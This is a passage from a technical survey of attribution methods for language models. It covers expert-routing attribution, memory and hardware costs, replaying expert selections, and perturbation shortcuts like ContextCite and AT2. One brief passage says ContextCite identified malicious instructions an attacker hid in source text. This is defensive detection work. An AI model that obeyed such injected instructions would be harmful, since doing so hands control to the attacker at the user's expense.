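Removing a single expert from a single layer barely affects a prediction, but the router's ranking matters a great deal when the model can use only one routed expert. Li, Wang and colleagues restricted Qwen1.5-MoE to its shared experts plus one routed expert. The correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens 82% of the time with the highest-ranked routed expert, close to the normal 85%, but only 4% of the time with the second-ranked expert and 3% with no routed expert. They infer that shared experts do general work and routed experts refine it. The experiment shows that the model needs both, but not that they divide the work in this way.

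### Tracing a router score to earlier layers

A different set of scores explains why the router selected an expert. The router gives expert n a score by taking the dot product of its normalised input with a learned vector r_n. The input is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, split the score into one part per component c:

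s_n = Σ_c r_n · (γ ⊙ c) / RMS(x)

Here x is the full input before normalisation, and γ holds the normalisation's learned weights. Every component shares the same divisor, so the parts add up exactly to the router score. The method can then split an attention block's part among its heads and an expert layer's part among its experts.

A component affects the selection only if it treats experts differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore measure its influence by the variance of the scores it gives to all the experts in a layer. Suppose a router picks one of three experts:

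| Component | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Variance | Expert 2 minus expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Earlier expert layer | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.136 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.109 | 0.5 |

The embedding adds the same amount to each expert's score, so it does not affect the choice. The router selects expert 2, and the last column accounts for its lead over the runner-up. Variance is a broader measure because it also counts differences among experts that had no chance of being selected.

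Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to short web texts in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. The token's own embedding strongly affected routing in the first layers, but its influence faded quickly, and earlier expert layers then usually had more influence than attention layers. A few experts had unusually strong influence. In OLMoE, the influence of expert 9 in layer 1 was greatest around layer 6. Setting the scores from this expert to zero changed the ranking of the selected experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than doing the same for any other layer-1 expert.

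The zeroing test removes the same direct contribution that the variance measures, so it is not fully independent evidence. A further experiment found an indirect effect. Expert 9 controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 becomes active, and the two strongly influence later routing only when both are present. A direct decomposition attributes to expert 14 its own part of that influence, but attributes nothing to expert 9 for activating it.

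Attention can have a large effect in some cases. When Li, Wang and colleagues suppressed one attention head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE, the average gate probability of the top four experts fell by 54%, and the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answers fell by 29%. Forcing one expert in layer 20 to run brought the mean reciprocal rank back to 85% of its original value, recovering about half of the loss.

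### Testing explanations of the router's choice

Javat and Kazakov compared such explanations with full interventions in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (September 2026). They built small mixture-of-experts models from SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M, each with 16 routed experts per layer, two of which run for each token. The target score was the margin between the second selected expert and the best one left out. For 96 routing decisions per model, they intervened on earlier components one at a time, let the rest of the model recompute, and measured the change in the margin.

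The table compares the component rankings with the measured effects, averaged over three training runs. The two middle rows use the decomposition of Li, Zhang and colleagues.

| Score for each component | Rank correlation, SmolLM2 | Rank correlation, Gemma | Top component correct, SmolLM2 | Top component correct, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × component | 0.721 | 0.782 | 33% | 52% |
| Variance of router scores | 0.653 | 0.672 | 9% | 38% |
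| Direct contribution to the margin | 0.570 | 0.620 | 21% | 39% |
| Size of the component's output | 0.662 | 0.600 | 32% | 26% |
| Random | −0.030 | −0.068 | 1% | 4% |

Gradient × component is gradient × input applied to each component's output, with the margin as the target score. It does best because the gradient includes effects that pass through later layers, which the direct decomposition leaves out. But it still ranks the wrong component as most important in two thirds of SmolLM2 decisions and nearly half of Gemma decisions. On SmolLM2, ranking components by size beats both versions of the decomposition. However, the decomposition needs no backward pass if the program saves the components during the forward pass, while the gradient method needs one for each routing decision.

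The study mainly proposes adding a separate memory that carries information from router to router, with each layer adding an entry. The entries form a routing ledger, whose parts add up exactly to the memory's contribution to any later margin. But an entry's share of that sum can differ from its causal importance. In one SmolLM2 training run, the ledger scores correlated at 0.369 with the effects of removing entries, compared with 0.769 for gradient × entry. In the Gemma run, the figures were 0.823 and 0.890. All these models have about 1.4 billion parameters, so the rankings may differ in much larger ones.

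### Whether another choice would have been better

An explanation of the router's choice does not show that the choice was good. Yoon and colleagues, who found better alternatives for uncertain tokens, also measured how much better they were. In this counterfactual analysis, from May 2026, they sampled 32 alternatives for each token by adding random noise to the router scores. For each selection, they recorded the probability of the actual next token in correct solutions to maths problems. The results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B depend on how confident the model was, averaged over the alternatives:

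| Average probability of the next token | Share of tokens | Standard selection was best | Probability, standard selection | Probability, best selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Up to 50% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For the least certain tokens, the best selection raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points. The increase was smaller in the first and middle layers (11.4 and 12.8 points), where later routers can still respond to the change. In the last layers of GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, the increase was 11.8, 24.9 and 20.8 points.

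These gaps overstate how much a better router could gain, because the researchers identified the best selection using the next token, which a router cannot see. The 0.8% is also weaker evidence against the standard selection than it appears, even though a random pick from the 33 selections would be best 3% of the time. The alternatives are random variations on the standard selection, so the standard one tends to rank near the middle and is rarely the best or the worst. For the least certain tokens, it still ranked among the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly above the 30% expected by chance.

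A training experiment is better evidence that the router itself is partly at fault. Yoon and colleagues updated only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the parameters, to favour the better selections. This alone changed the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B on competition maths problems. A high router score therefore does not necessarily mean that the expert was the most useful one available, especially for an uncertain token.

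### Training experts to be more distinct

If two experts compute nearly the same thing, dividing credit between them is partly arbitrary. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* whether making experts more distinct during training leads to more faithful attributions. They added a penalty for similarity between the experts' internal representations, tried three measures of that similarity, and kept the attribution method the same.

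The attributions scored input features, and the tests replaced features with average values, using cut-offs from the top 5% to the top 25% of features. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency improved on three datasets: app screenshots with wireframes, hospital records, and film posters with plot summaries. Kim and colleagues saw similar trends in an ordinary sparse mixture-of-experts model without assigned roles.

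The models were small multimodal classifiers on top of frozen encoders, not language models that generate text. Kim and colleagues tried 18 penalty strengths. Among those that kept accuracy within two percentage points of the original, they chose the one with the best comprehensiveness relative to random masking on validation data. The final results come from separate test data, but they show what a penalty tuned for faithfulness can achieve rather than the general effect of separation.

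The penalty also changes the model. If the new classifier relies on fewer features, its comprehensiveness can rise even if the attributions are no more accurate. The rescaling that Edin and colleagues propose would help check for this.

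## Memory and hardware limits

A program that only generates text can discard most of a layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. If an attribution program stores them all for the backward pass, they can take up more memory than the model's weights when the prompt is long.

### A budget for Llama 2-70b

Llama 2-70b has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. The table shows the estimated memory needed for one attribution at the model's full context of 4,096 tokens, if the program stores everything at 16 bits (two bytes) per number.

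| Item | How to count it | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| Attention matrices | 80 layers × 64 heads × 4,096² × 2 bytes | 172 GB |
| Other activations | 80 layers × 4,096 tokens × 112,640 numbers × 2 bytes | 74 GB |
| Activation gradients | One layer at a time | about 3 GB |
| Total | | about 389 GB |

The attention matrices hold one weight for every pair of positions in every head, which comes to 2.1 GB per layer. Doubling the prompt length quadruples their size but only doubles the size of the other activations. At 1,000 tokens, the matrices would take about 10 GB and the other activations 18 GB.

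These other activations are the values that a layer's nonlinear steps need in the backward pass. They include the inputs to the two normalisations, the queries, keys and values, and three vectors of 28,672 numbers from the gated feedforward block. Activation gradients take little memory because the program can discard each layer's gradients once it has passed them to the layer below.

The table omits weight gradients because an attribution does not change the weights. Switching them off saves another 140 GB, plus the memory for some activations. For a linear layer y = Wx, the gradient for x is Wᵀ times the gradient for y, so the program needs x only to compute the gradient for W. The explicit version of LRP loses part of this saving because its ε-rule uses both x and y.

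Training a model takes far more memory than attribution. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report by NVIDIA, estimates that training Llama-405B on 8,000-token sequences takes about 12,900 GB. Weight gradients and optimiser states account for half of that, and attribution needs neither. Activations account for another 5,575 GB, so they are the main target for saving memory in both training and attribution.

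### Activation checkpointing

Activation checkpointing stores only some activations during the forward pass. When the backward pass needs a missing activation, the program recomputes it from the nearest stored one. In total, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The standard analysis divides N layers into about √N segments of √N layers each. The program stores the input to each segment and recomputes one segment at a time, so it never holds more than about 2√N layers' worth of results. Achtibat and colleagues give this square-root growth in their table of memory requirements and in the documentation of their library, LXT. The paper's prose describes the growth as logarithmic, which is probably a slip. Logarithmic growth is possible if the program nests checkpoints, but that takes more than two forward passes.

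The square-root scheme splits Llama 2-70b into nine segments of up to nine layers. Recomputing one segment takes about 28 GB of memory, compared with 246 GB for storing all the activations. A simpler scheme, which stores the input to each of the 80 layers and recomputes one layer at a time, needs only about 8.5 GB. The stored inputs take 5.4 GB, and the activations inside one layer take 3.1 GB. The stored inputs grow in proportion to depth, but by only 67 MB per layer.

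Recomputation increases total computation by a larger percentage in attribution than in training. In training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it calculates gradients for both activations and weights. An extra forward pass therefore adds about 33%, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports. When attribution doesn't calculate weight gradients, its backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so an extra forward pass adds about 50%.

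The program can also move activations to the computer's main memory and fetch them back when the backward pass needs them. In NVIDIA's training tests on DeepSeek-V3, moving the activations of selected parts of each layer reduced GPU memory use by 10.7% and training speed by 1.6%. The copying ran alongside other computation, which is easier when there is a lot of computation to do.

### The AttnLRP benchmark

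Achtibat and colleagues measured the time and peak memory needed to compute a single attribution on a machine with four 40 GB A100 GPUs. They compared AttnLRP, using checkpointing, with perturbation methods that run the model once per token, on prompts of 32 to 4,096 tokens. On Llama 2-70b, the perturbation methods worked at the full 4,096 tokens, but AttnLRP could not reach that length because it needed more than the 160 GB available.

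By the estimate above, checkpointing should have brought the total down to about 150 GB. The problem is probably how the memory divides among the cards. Each card holds about 35 GB of 16-bit weights, which leaves 5 GB. It also needs 1.3 GB for its share of the checkpoints, 3.1 GB for one recomputed layer, and 2.1 GB for the gradient for that layer's attention matrices. That makes 6.5 GB, not counting any extra copies that the explicit LRP rules create. A perturbation method needs no checkpoints or gradients and can discard each layer's attention matrices straight away.

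Perturbation uses less memory but needs far more computation. At 4,096 tokens, it needs 4,096 forward passes, while AttnLRP with checkpointing needs the equivalent of about three. This difference of more than a thousandfold usually justifies finding a larger machine or reducing attention's memory use so that AttnLRP can run.

### Fused attention kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a fused kernel that computes attention in one operation without ever storing a full attention matrix. It goes through the keys and values in blocks and keeps three running results for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ), and the weighted sum of the values (o). When a new block arrives with scores s_j and values v_j, the kernel updates them:

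m′ = max(m, largest s_j)

ℓ′ = e^(m−m′) ℓ + Σ_j e^(s_j−m′)

o′ = e^(m−m′) o + Σ_j e^(s_j−m′) v_j

After the last block, o/ℓ equals the head's output under ordinary attention, apart from rounding. In the backward pass, the kernel recomputes each block of weights from the queries and keys. The 172 GB of attention matrices therefore never has to be stored.

The weights exist only briefly inside the kernel, so other code cannot read or change them. Achtibat and colleagues left FlashAttention off in their benchmark because AtMan, LRP and the rollout methods needed access to the weights. For some of these methods the restriction comes from the implementation rather than the mathematics:

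| Method | Works with a fused kernel? |
|---|---|
| Saliency, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, Jacobian Scopes | Yes, because the kernel returns ordinary gradients |
| Leave-one-out and deletion tests | Yes, because they need only forward passes |
| CP-LRP | Yes, if the program discards the gradients for queries and keys |
| AttnLRP | Yes in its gradient form, if the program rescales the gradients |
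| Attention rollout and its gradient-weighted version | No, because they use the full matrices |
| AtMan | Not with a standard kernel, because it changes attention inside each head |
| HETA | No, because it uses attention weights, and these kernels usually lack second derivatives |

The entry for AttnLRP follows from its product rule, which passes half of the usual gradient to each factor. A value vector goes through one such product before the head's output, so its gradient is multiplied by ½. A query or key goes through two, so its gradient is multiplied by ¼. The softmax keeps its ordinary derivative, which the kernel already computes.

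With a fused kernel and a checkpoint at every layer, AttnLRP on Llama 2-70b would need about 38 GB on each of the benchmark's four cards for a 4,096-token prompt. By this estimate it would just fit, but the program also needs some working memory, so a slightly longer prompt could still exceed the available memory.

Methods that use the full matrices can still save memory by working layer by layer. For gradient-weighted rollout, a program can keep only the row for the target position, multiply it by each layer's matrix as the backward pass reaches that layer, then discard the matrix. With checkpointing, the program needs only one layer's attention weights and their gradients at a time, about 4.3 GB for this model.

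### Why serving engines usually cannot run a backward pass

Companies typically run deployed models with serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which gain speed by leaving out what a backward pass needs. These engines do not record the operations of the forward pass, they overwrite activations as soon as possible, and many of their kernels have no backward version.

Inference engines cache the keys and values of earlier tokens so that they do not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Gradients for the prompt would have to pass back through those cached values, which the engine may have computed seconds earlier or for another request that began with the same text.

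Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, has the same limitation. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers generate the answers with a serving engine and compute gradients with a separate training engine that loads the same weights. An analyst who wants gradient or relevance scores similarly has to save the exact tokens from the serving engine and run them through a second program.

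Perturbation methods can run on the serving engine if it returns the probabilities of the original answer. Replacing token 3,000 does not affect the keys and values of the first 2,999 tokens, so the engine can reuse those from its cache. Over a full leave-one-out run, this saves roughly half of the token processing.

### Measured run times

Huang and Chan timed eight attribution methods on film reviews, using a single 48 GB GPU. The figures are average seconds per review:

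| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

DeepLIFT, a propagation method, compares activations with those from a baseline input. ReAGent repeatedly replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a smaller language model. Explaining 1,000 reviews on Llama would take about ten minutes with gradient × input and twelve and a half hours with Value Zeroing.

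Two of the slower methods ran with settings that reduced their running time. Integrated Gradients used 16 steps but took only about ten times as long as gradient × input, probably because it processed eight steps at once. If time grows in proportion to the number of steps, the 2,048 steps that Nguyen tried on another model would take about 14 minutes per review. Huang and Chan also limited ReAGent's search to keep its running time manageable.

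The ranking can change with text length, because a method that perturbs every token needs more passes for longer text, and each pass also takes longer.

### Quantised weights

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4, together with scaling factors shared by groups of weights. At 4 bits, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model shrink from 140 GB to about 35 GB. Huang and Chan used quantisation to evaluate attributions for Llama-3.1-70B on a single 80 GB GPU. Quantising the weights does not shrink the activations, so a long prompt can still exhaust the memory.

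If only the weights are quantised, the program converts them back to 16 bits for each multiplication and computes ordinary gradients in the backward pass. These gradients are exact for the quantised model, apart from rounding in the calculation itself. If the model also rounds its activations, the derivative of that rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the program has to substitute another rule for that derivative.

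There is little evidence on how well the scores from a quantised copy explain the original model. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) comes closest, with a small experiment on six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model which input words had mattered. Quantisation lowered the average faithfulness of the answers, more so for smaller models, and no quantisation method was consistently best.

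The experiment tested the models' ability to report on themselves, which quantisation could damage without changing gradient scores much. The paper suggests that quantisation may not greatly affect other kinds of explanation, because they depend more on the technique than on the model. There is reason to doubt this conjecture for gradients and relevance, which are calculated directly from the weights. Huang and Chan did not run the 70B model at both precisions, so their results do not settle the question.

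If users get answers from a quantised model, the explanation should be of that model. If the quantised copy is used only to save memory, the analyst can run both the original and quantised models on a few short prompts and compare the attribution rankings. A deletion test for the final explanation should use the original model where possible, since running a model with tokens removed takes much less memory than computing attributions.

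### Keeping the experts in memory

The main model of DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token. At 16 bits each, the active parameters would take 74 GB, small enough for one 80 GB card. But all the parameters together take 1,342 GB, so the weights alone need at least 17 such cards.

Loading only the active experts saves little memory. DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256 experts per layer for each token. If the selections were random, a prompt of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in each layer. Real selections are less even, so the share may be lower, but the program cannot determine which experts a layer needs until the tokens reach it. Activations are also larger than one would expect from the number of active parameters, because each expert layer processes eight copies of every token.

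Expert parallelism spreads the experts over many devices. In each expert layer, a dispatch step sends every token's vector to the devices that hold its experts, and a combine step brings the results back. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, the 58 expert layers of DeepSeek-V3 require 116 of these exchanges in a forward pass. The backward pass needs as many again, because the gradients have to travel the same routes in reverse. Checkpointing whole layers repeats the forward exchanges as well:

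| Attribution run on DeepSeek-V3 | Exchanges between devices |
|---|---|
| One forward pass | 116 |
| Gradient × input or LRP | 232 |
| The same with full checkpointing | 348 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps, no checkpointing | 11,600 |
| Leave-one-out, 1,000 tokens | 116,000 |

Without optimisation, these exchanges take about 20% of training time when fast links connect all the devices, and 40–60% when the traffic has to cross between machines. NVIDIA's software hides most of this delay by running the forward pass of one batch during the backward pass of another. An analyst explaining a single prompt with LRP can't do this because there is no second batch. Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out use multiple independent runs, so the program can overlap them or group them into shared exchanges.

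Checkpointing only selected operations suits expert models better. The program can recompute normalisations and activation functions, which take little compute and need no communication, and store the results whose recomputation would require another exchange between devices. In NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 training setup, recomputing the normalisations, the activation functions and one projection in the attention block saved 42.4 GB per device.

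### When the second engine selects different experts

The same weights can give different results in two programs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In one common 16-bit format, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Different programs add numbers in different orders, and one program may change its order when it handles a different number of requests at once.

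The resulting differences usually stay small in a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts model they can change which experts are selected, first in one layer and then in later ones. An attribution from the second engine would then correctly explain a different computation from the one that produced the user's output.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often training and inference engines route the same token to different experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine SGLang, then ran the same tokens through the training engine Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

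The effect on the output was usually much smaller. Ma and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the engines' predictions at 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. However, tokens to which one engine gave more than twice the other's probability were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model. An analyst investigating a strange answer may be more likely than average to encounter one of these tokens.

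Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in September 2026. They measured the difference between engines in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the token. For a dense model, the differences stayed close to zero. For a mixture-of-experts model, most were also small, but some were very large. Large differences in the underlying logits became more common as the engines disagreed in more layers.

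The size of these log-odds differences hardly depended on the model's confidence, but the same difference changes the probability less when the model is confident. A drop of 1 in log-odds lowers a probability of 50% to 27%, but a probability of 99% only to 97%. Comparing probabilities can therefore hide a mismatch on confident tokens, even though the logit or log-odds that an attribution would explain is different.

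### Replaying the original selection

Routing replay removes much of the mismatch by freezing the routing to the experts selected in the serving engine's run, which produced the output the user saw. The second engine still calculates the gate weights from its own router logits, so gradients can pass through them. Ma and colleagues developed their version to stabilise reinforcement learning.

Replay lowered the KL divergence from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the level of the dense model, and made large disagreements about ten times rarer. *Relax* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning system, reports a smaller improvement of about 38% on the same model, using a different measure of mismatch. Neither study compared attributions with and without replay, so the benefit for explanations is inferred from the closer match in output.

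The software needed to record and reuse expert selections already exists. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system in which SGLang returns the selected experts along with the generated tokens, and Megatron can enforce a recorded selection. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing selections from vLLM in the same way. ZAYA1-8B uses only one expert per token in each layer, so a single changed selection replaces the routed expert's entire contribution.

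*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between replaying selections from the serving engine and replaying earlier selections from the training engine. The second keeps training steps consistent with one another, but it would not help here because it does not reproduce what the serving engine did.

The record of expert selections has to cover the prompt as well as the answer. If the serving engine reuses cached keys and values for part of the prompt, it does not run the routers on those tokens again, so Ma and colleagues store the expert selections alongside the cache. This takes little space. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 experts in each of 48 layers, so at one byte per selection the record takes 384 bytes per token, or about 1.6 MB for 4,096 tokens.

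If the original expert selections are no longer available, the analyst can at least find out which ones rounding could have changed. These are the selections with a very small gap in router probability between the last selected expert and the next one. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) records this gap in its comparison of hardware from different manufacturers. Where the gap is very small, the analyst can repeat the attribution with the next expert in place of the last selected one and see whether the highest-scoring tokens stay the same.

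Even with replay, the other calculations differ slightly between engines. Before attribution, the analyst should compare the target token's log-odds in the second engine with the value from the original run. If the two values differ greatly, the second engine has not reproduced the output that needs explaining.

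## Cheaper approximations and models without internal access

Perturbation methods need much less memory than a backward pass and can often run on the serving engine. But they are slow, because exact leave-one-out takes one forward pass for each removed span, plus one for the full prompt. The table gives the number of passes for a 4,000-token prompt and the estimated time for a dense 70-billion-parameter model at the peak speed of one A100.

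| Unit | Spans | Forward passes | Tokens processed | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 4,000 | 4,001 | 16 million | 2 hours |
| Sentence | 200 | 201 | 800,000 | 6 minutes |
| Paragraph | 20 | 21 | 80,000 | 36 seconds |

Scoring paragraphs is often affordable without any shortcut. Scoring every token this way rarely is.

### AttriBoT's shortcuts

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways to approximate leave-one-out scores for sentences and paragraphs.

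The simplest way to reduce computation is to reuse the cached keys and values of the text before each removed sentence, which in theory halves it. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times, and the scores changed only because of rounding.

Hierarchical search first scores whole paragraphs by removing them one at a time. It then joins the highest-scoring paragraphs into a shorter prompt and scores their sentences the same way. With 20 paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping four paragraphs takes 20 passes over 3,800 tokens and 40 passes over 780, about 7.4 times less computation than scoring all 200 sentences. The search relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several articles, paragraph scores and these sums correlated at 0.97. Shortening the prompt can still distort the scores.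 If two paragraphs state the same fact and the search drops one, the sentence in the other gets a higher score than exact leave-one-out would give it.

A proxy model is a smaller model that computes the scores in place of the large one. The program gives it the large model's answer and measures how the probability it assigns to that answer changes when a sentence is removed. On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and those from a 1-billion-parameter Llama at 0.88. The speed-up is roughly the ratio of the model sizes, so the 8-billion-parameter model is about 9 times faster and the 1-billion-parameter model about 70 times faster.

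The proxy can also shortlist sentences for the large model to rescore. With the 8-billion-parameter model as proxy, a shortlist of ten sentences, out of an average of 41, contained 85% of those with unusually high scores under the large model. Rescoring ten short sentences adds little computation, so this is a sensible default when the large model is available.

Combining the shortcuts sped up attribution more than 300 times, making it about 30 times faster than generating the answer. At that speed, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel report a drop of only 10% in mean average precision, a measure of how highly a method ranks the right items, when the scores are compared with human annotations of the evidence. They also found that the shortcuts preserved agreement with people better than agreement with the large model's exact scores, so the loss on exact scores is probably larger than 10%.

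### Fitting a sparse model to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at once and work out the individual effects by regression:

1. Keep or delete each sentence with equal probability, and repeat this to get n shortened prompts.
2. For each one, compute the probability p of the original response and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)).
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, using LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero.
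4. Use the coefficients as the sentences' scores.

In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, but LASSO can if only a few sentences matter, which was usually the case in the tasks tested. For the 200-sentence prompt, 32 prompts of about half the original length total 64,000 tokens, compared with 800,000 for exact leave-one-out.

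With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient size, text similarity and leave-one-out in two tests, run on two small models and three datasets. One test was finding the sentences whose removal lowers the response's probability, and the other was predicting the effects of random deletions. The second test favours ContextCite, which learns its coefficients from the same kind of deletion. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini.

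ContextCite also found malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in the source text. The injected text was the highest-scoring source more than 95% of the time.

These scores differ from ordinary citations, which point to text that supports a statement. In the example of the summary with a wrong name, no sentence in the document supports the name, but a high score could identify the sentence that the model misread. If every sentence scores near zero, the name may have come from the model's training data.

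Randomly deleting half the text can credit repeated evidence that leave-one-out misses. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the target score is 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives both sentences 0. Under random deletion, the target averages 1 when the first sentence is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so an ordinary linear fit gives each sentence a coefficient of 0.5. Agreement with leave-one-out, the standard used to evaluate AttriBoT, therefore undervalues ContextCite on repetitive texts.

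### Refining from paragraphs to words

Deleting half the text leaves prompts that barely resemble the original. C-LIME, introduced in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also fits a linear model but drops only a few units at a time. It uses about five or ten deletions per unit, whereas standard LIME uses thousands in total, regardless of the text's length. Staying close to the original prompt makes C-LIME's scores more like those from leave-one-out, including the weakness with repeated evidence.

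Their framework, MExGen, scores large units first and splits only the most important ones into sentences, phrases and words. Unlike AttriBoT's hierarchical search, it can keep the paragraphs it doesn't split in the prompt as whole units. In the earlier example of a prompt with 20 paragraphs, splitting one paragraph into ten sentences gives 29 units, and splitting one of those sentences into 15 words gives 43. Even if the program rescores every unit after each split, leave-one-out takes 92 deletions in total to reach individual words, and C-LIME, at five per unit, takes 460.

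On summarisation and question answering, MExGen's explanations were more faithful than those from existing perturbation tools and those that models, including DeepSeek-V3, gave for their own answers. In a user study, participants perceived differences in faithfulness between some variants that had scored similarly in the automatic tests.

### Finding interactions between spans

A linear model cannot distinguish repeated evidence from evidence that works only in combination. If the answer in the earlier example required both sentences, the target would average 0.5 when the first is present and 0 when it is absent. Each coefficient would again be 0.5, the same as when the sentences repeat the same evidence.

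*SPEX* (2025), by Kang and colleagues, and its successor, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), also score sets of spans. For a set T among n spans, the score is a Fourier coefficient:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

where S runs over every possible selection of spans to keep, and f(S) is the target score with that selection. For the pair of sentences in the example, F is −¼ if they are redundant and +¼ if the answer needs both, so the sign separates the two cases.

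Computing the sum exactly would take 2ⁿ passes. ProxySPEX measures f on random selections, fits boosted decision trees to the results, and reads the coefficients off the trees. Decision trees suit this task because they build combinations from their parts, and interactions in language models tend to have the same structure. For the combinations with the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one span were also important.

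Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15–25% better than LASSO did, with roughly a tenth of the passes SPEX needs. It is still slow, because Butler and colleagues used between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n selections. For 200 sentences, that means 3,100–12,200 passes, many more than exact leave-one-out. For 20 paragraphs it means 170–690 passes, so the method is most practical for a few large spans that an analyst suspects of interacting.

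### Learning which attention heads to trust

Averaging attention weights over all heads is unreliable, but some heads do attend to the text that the model uses. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn one coefficient θ for each head h in each layer l. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh · a_lh(s)

where a_lh(s) is the head's attention to the source, averaged over the response. Their method, AT2, chooses the coefficients that best predict the effects of random deletions across a training set of 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each.

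Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as running ContextCite with 32 deletions on each of 2,000 responses. Afterwards, a new attribution takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the program must recompute the attention weights because a fused kernel did not store them. AT2 performed about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each response with many deletions, and it beat average attention and gradient size. Training on a general dataset worked about as well as training on the task itself. AT2 also attributed the answers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to sentences in its reasoning.

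AT2 requires access to attention weights or hidden states. Its coefficients apply only to the model they were trained on, and they are the same for every prompt. In a mixture-of-experts model, they could therefore capture the average effect of expert switching but not a switch that occurs only when one particular sentence is missing.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. Its learned scores were about as faithful as those from exhaustive perturbation across five benchmarks and four models, and they are available while the model is still reasoning.

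### Fast attribution for long responses

According to Pan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients can take more than ten hours to explain a 5,000-token response if each generated token gets its own run. Explaining the response's summed log-probability instead requires only one backward pass per integration step, but it doesn't show how one generated token influenced another.

FlashTrace, which sums attention over the whole span, avoids the separate runs by measuring something other than a gradient. If y is the sum of a component's output vectors over the span and z is the part that came from one source token, the source gets

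max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

This is how much smaller the output would become without z. Pan and colleagues describe it as a measure of information flow rather than a direct causal effect. They rely on deletion tests to show that it predicts direct causal effects.

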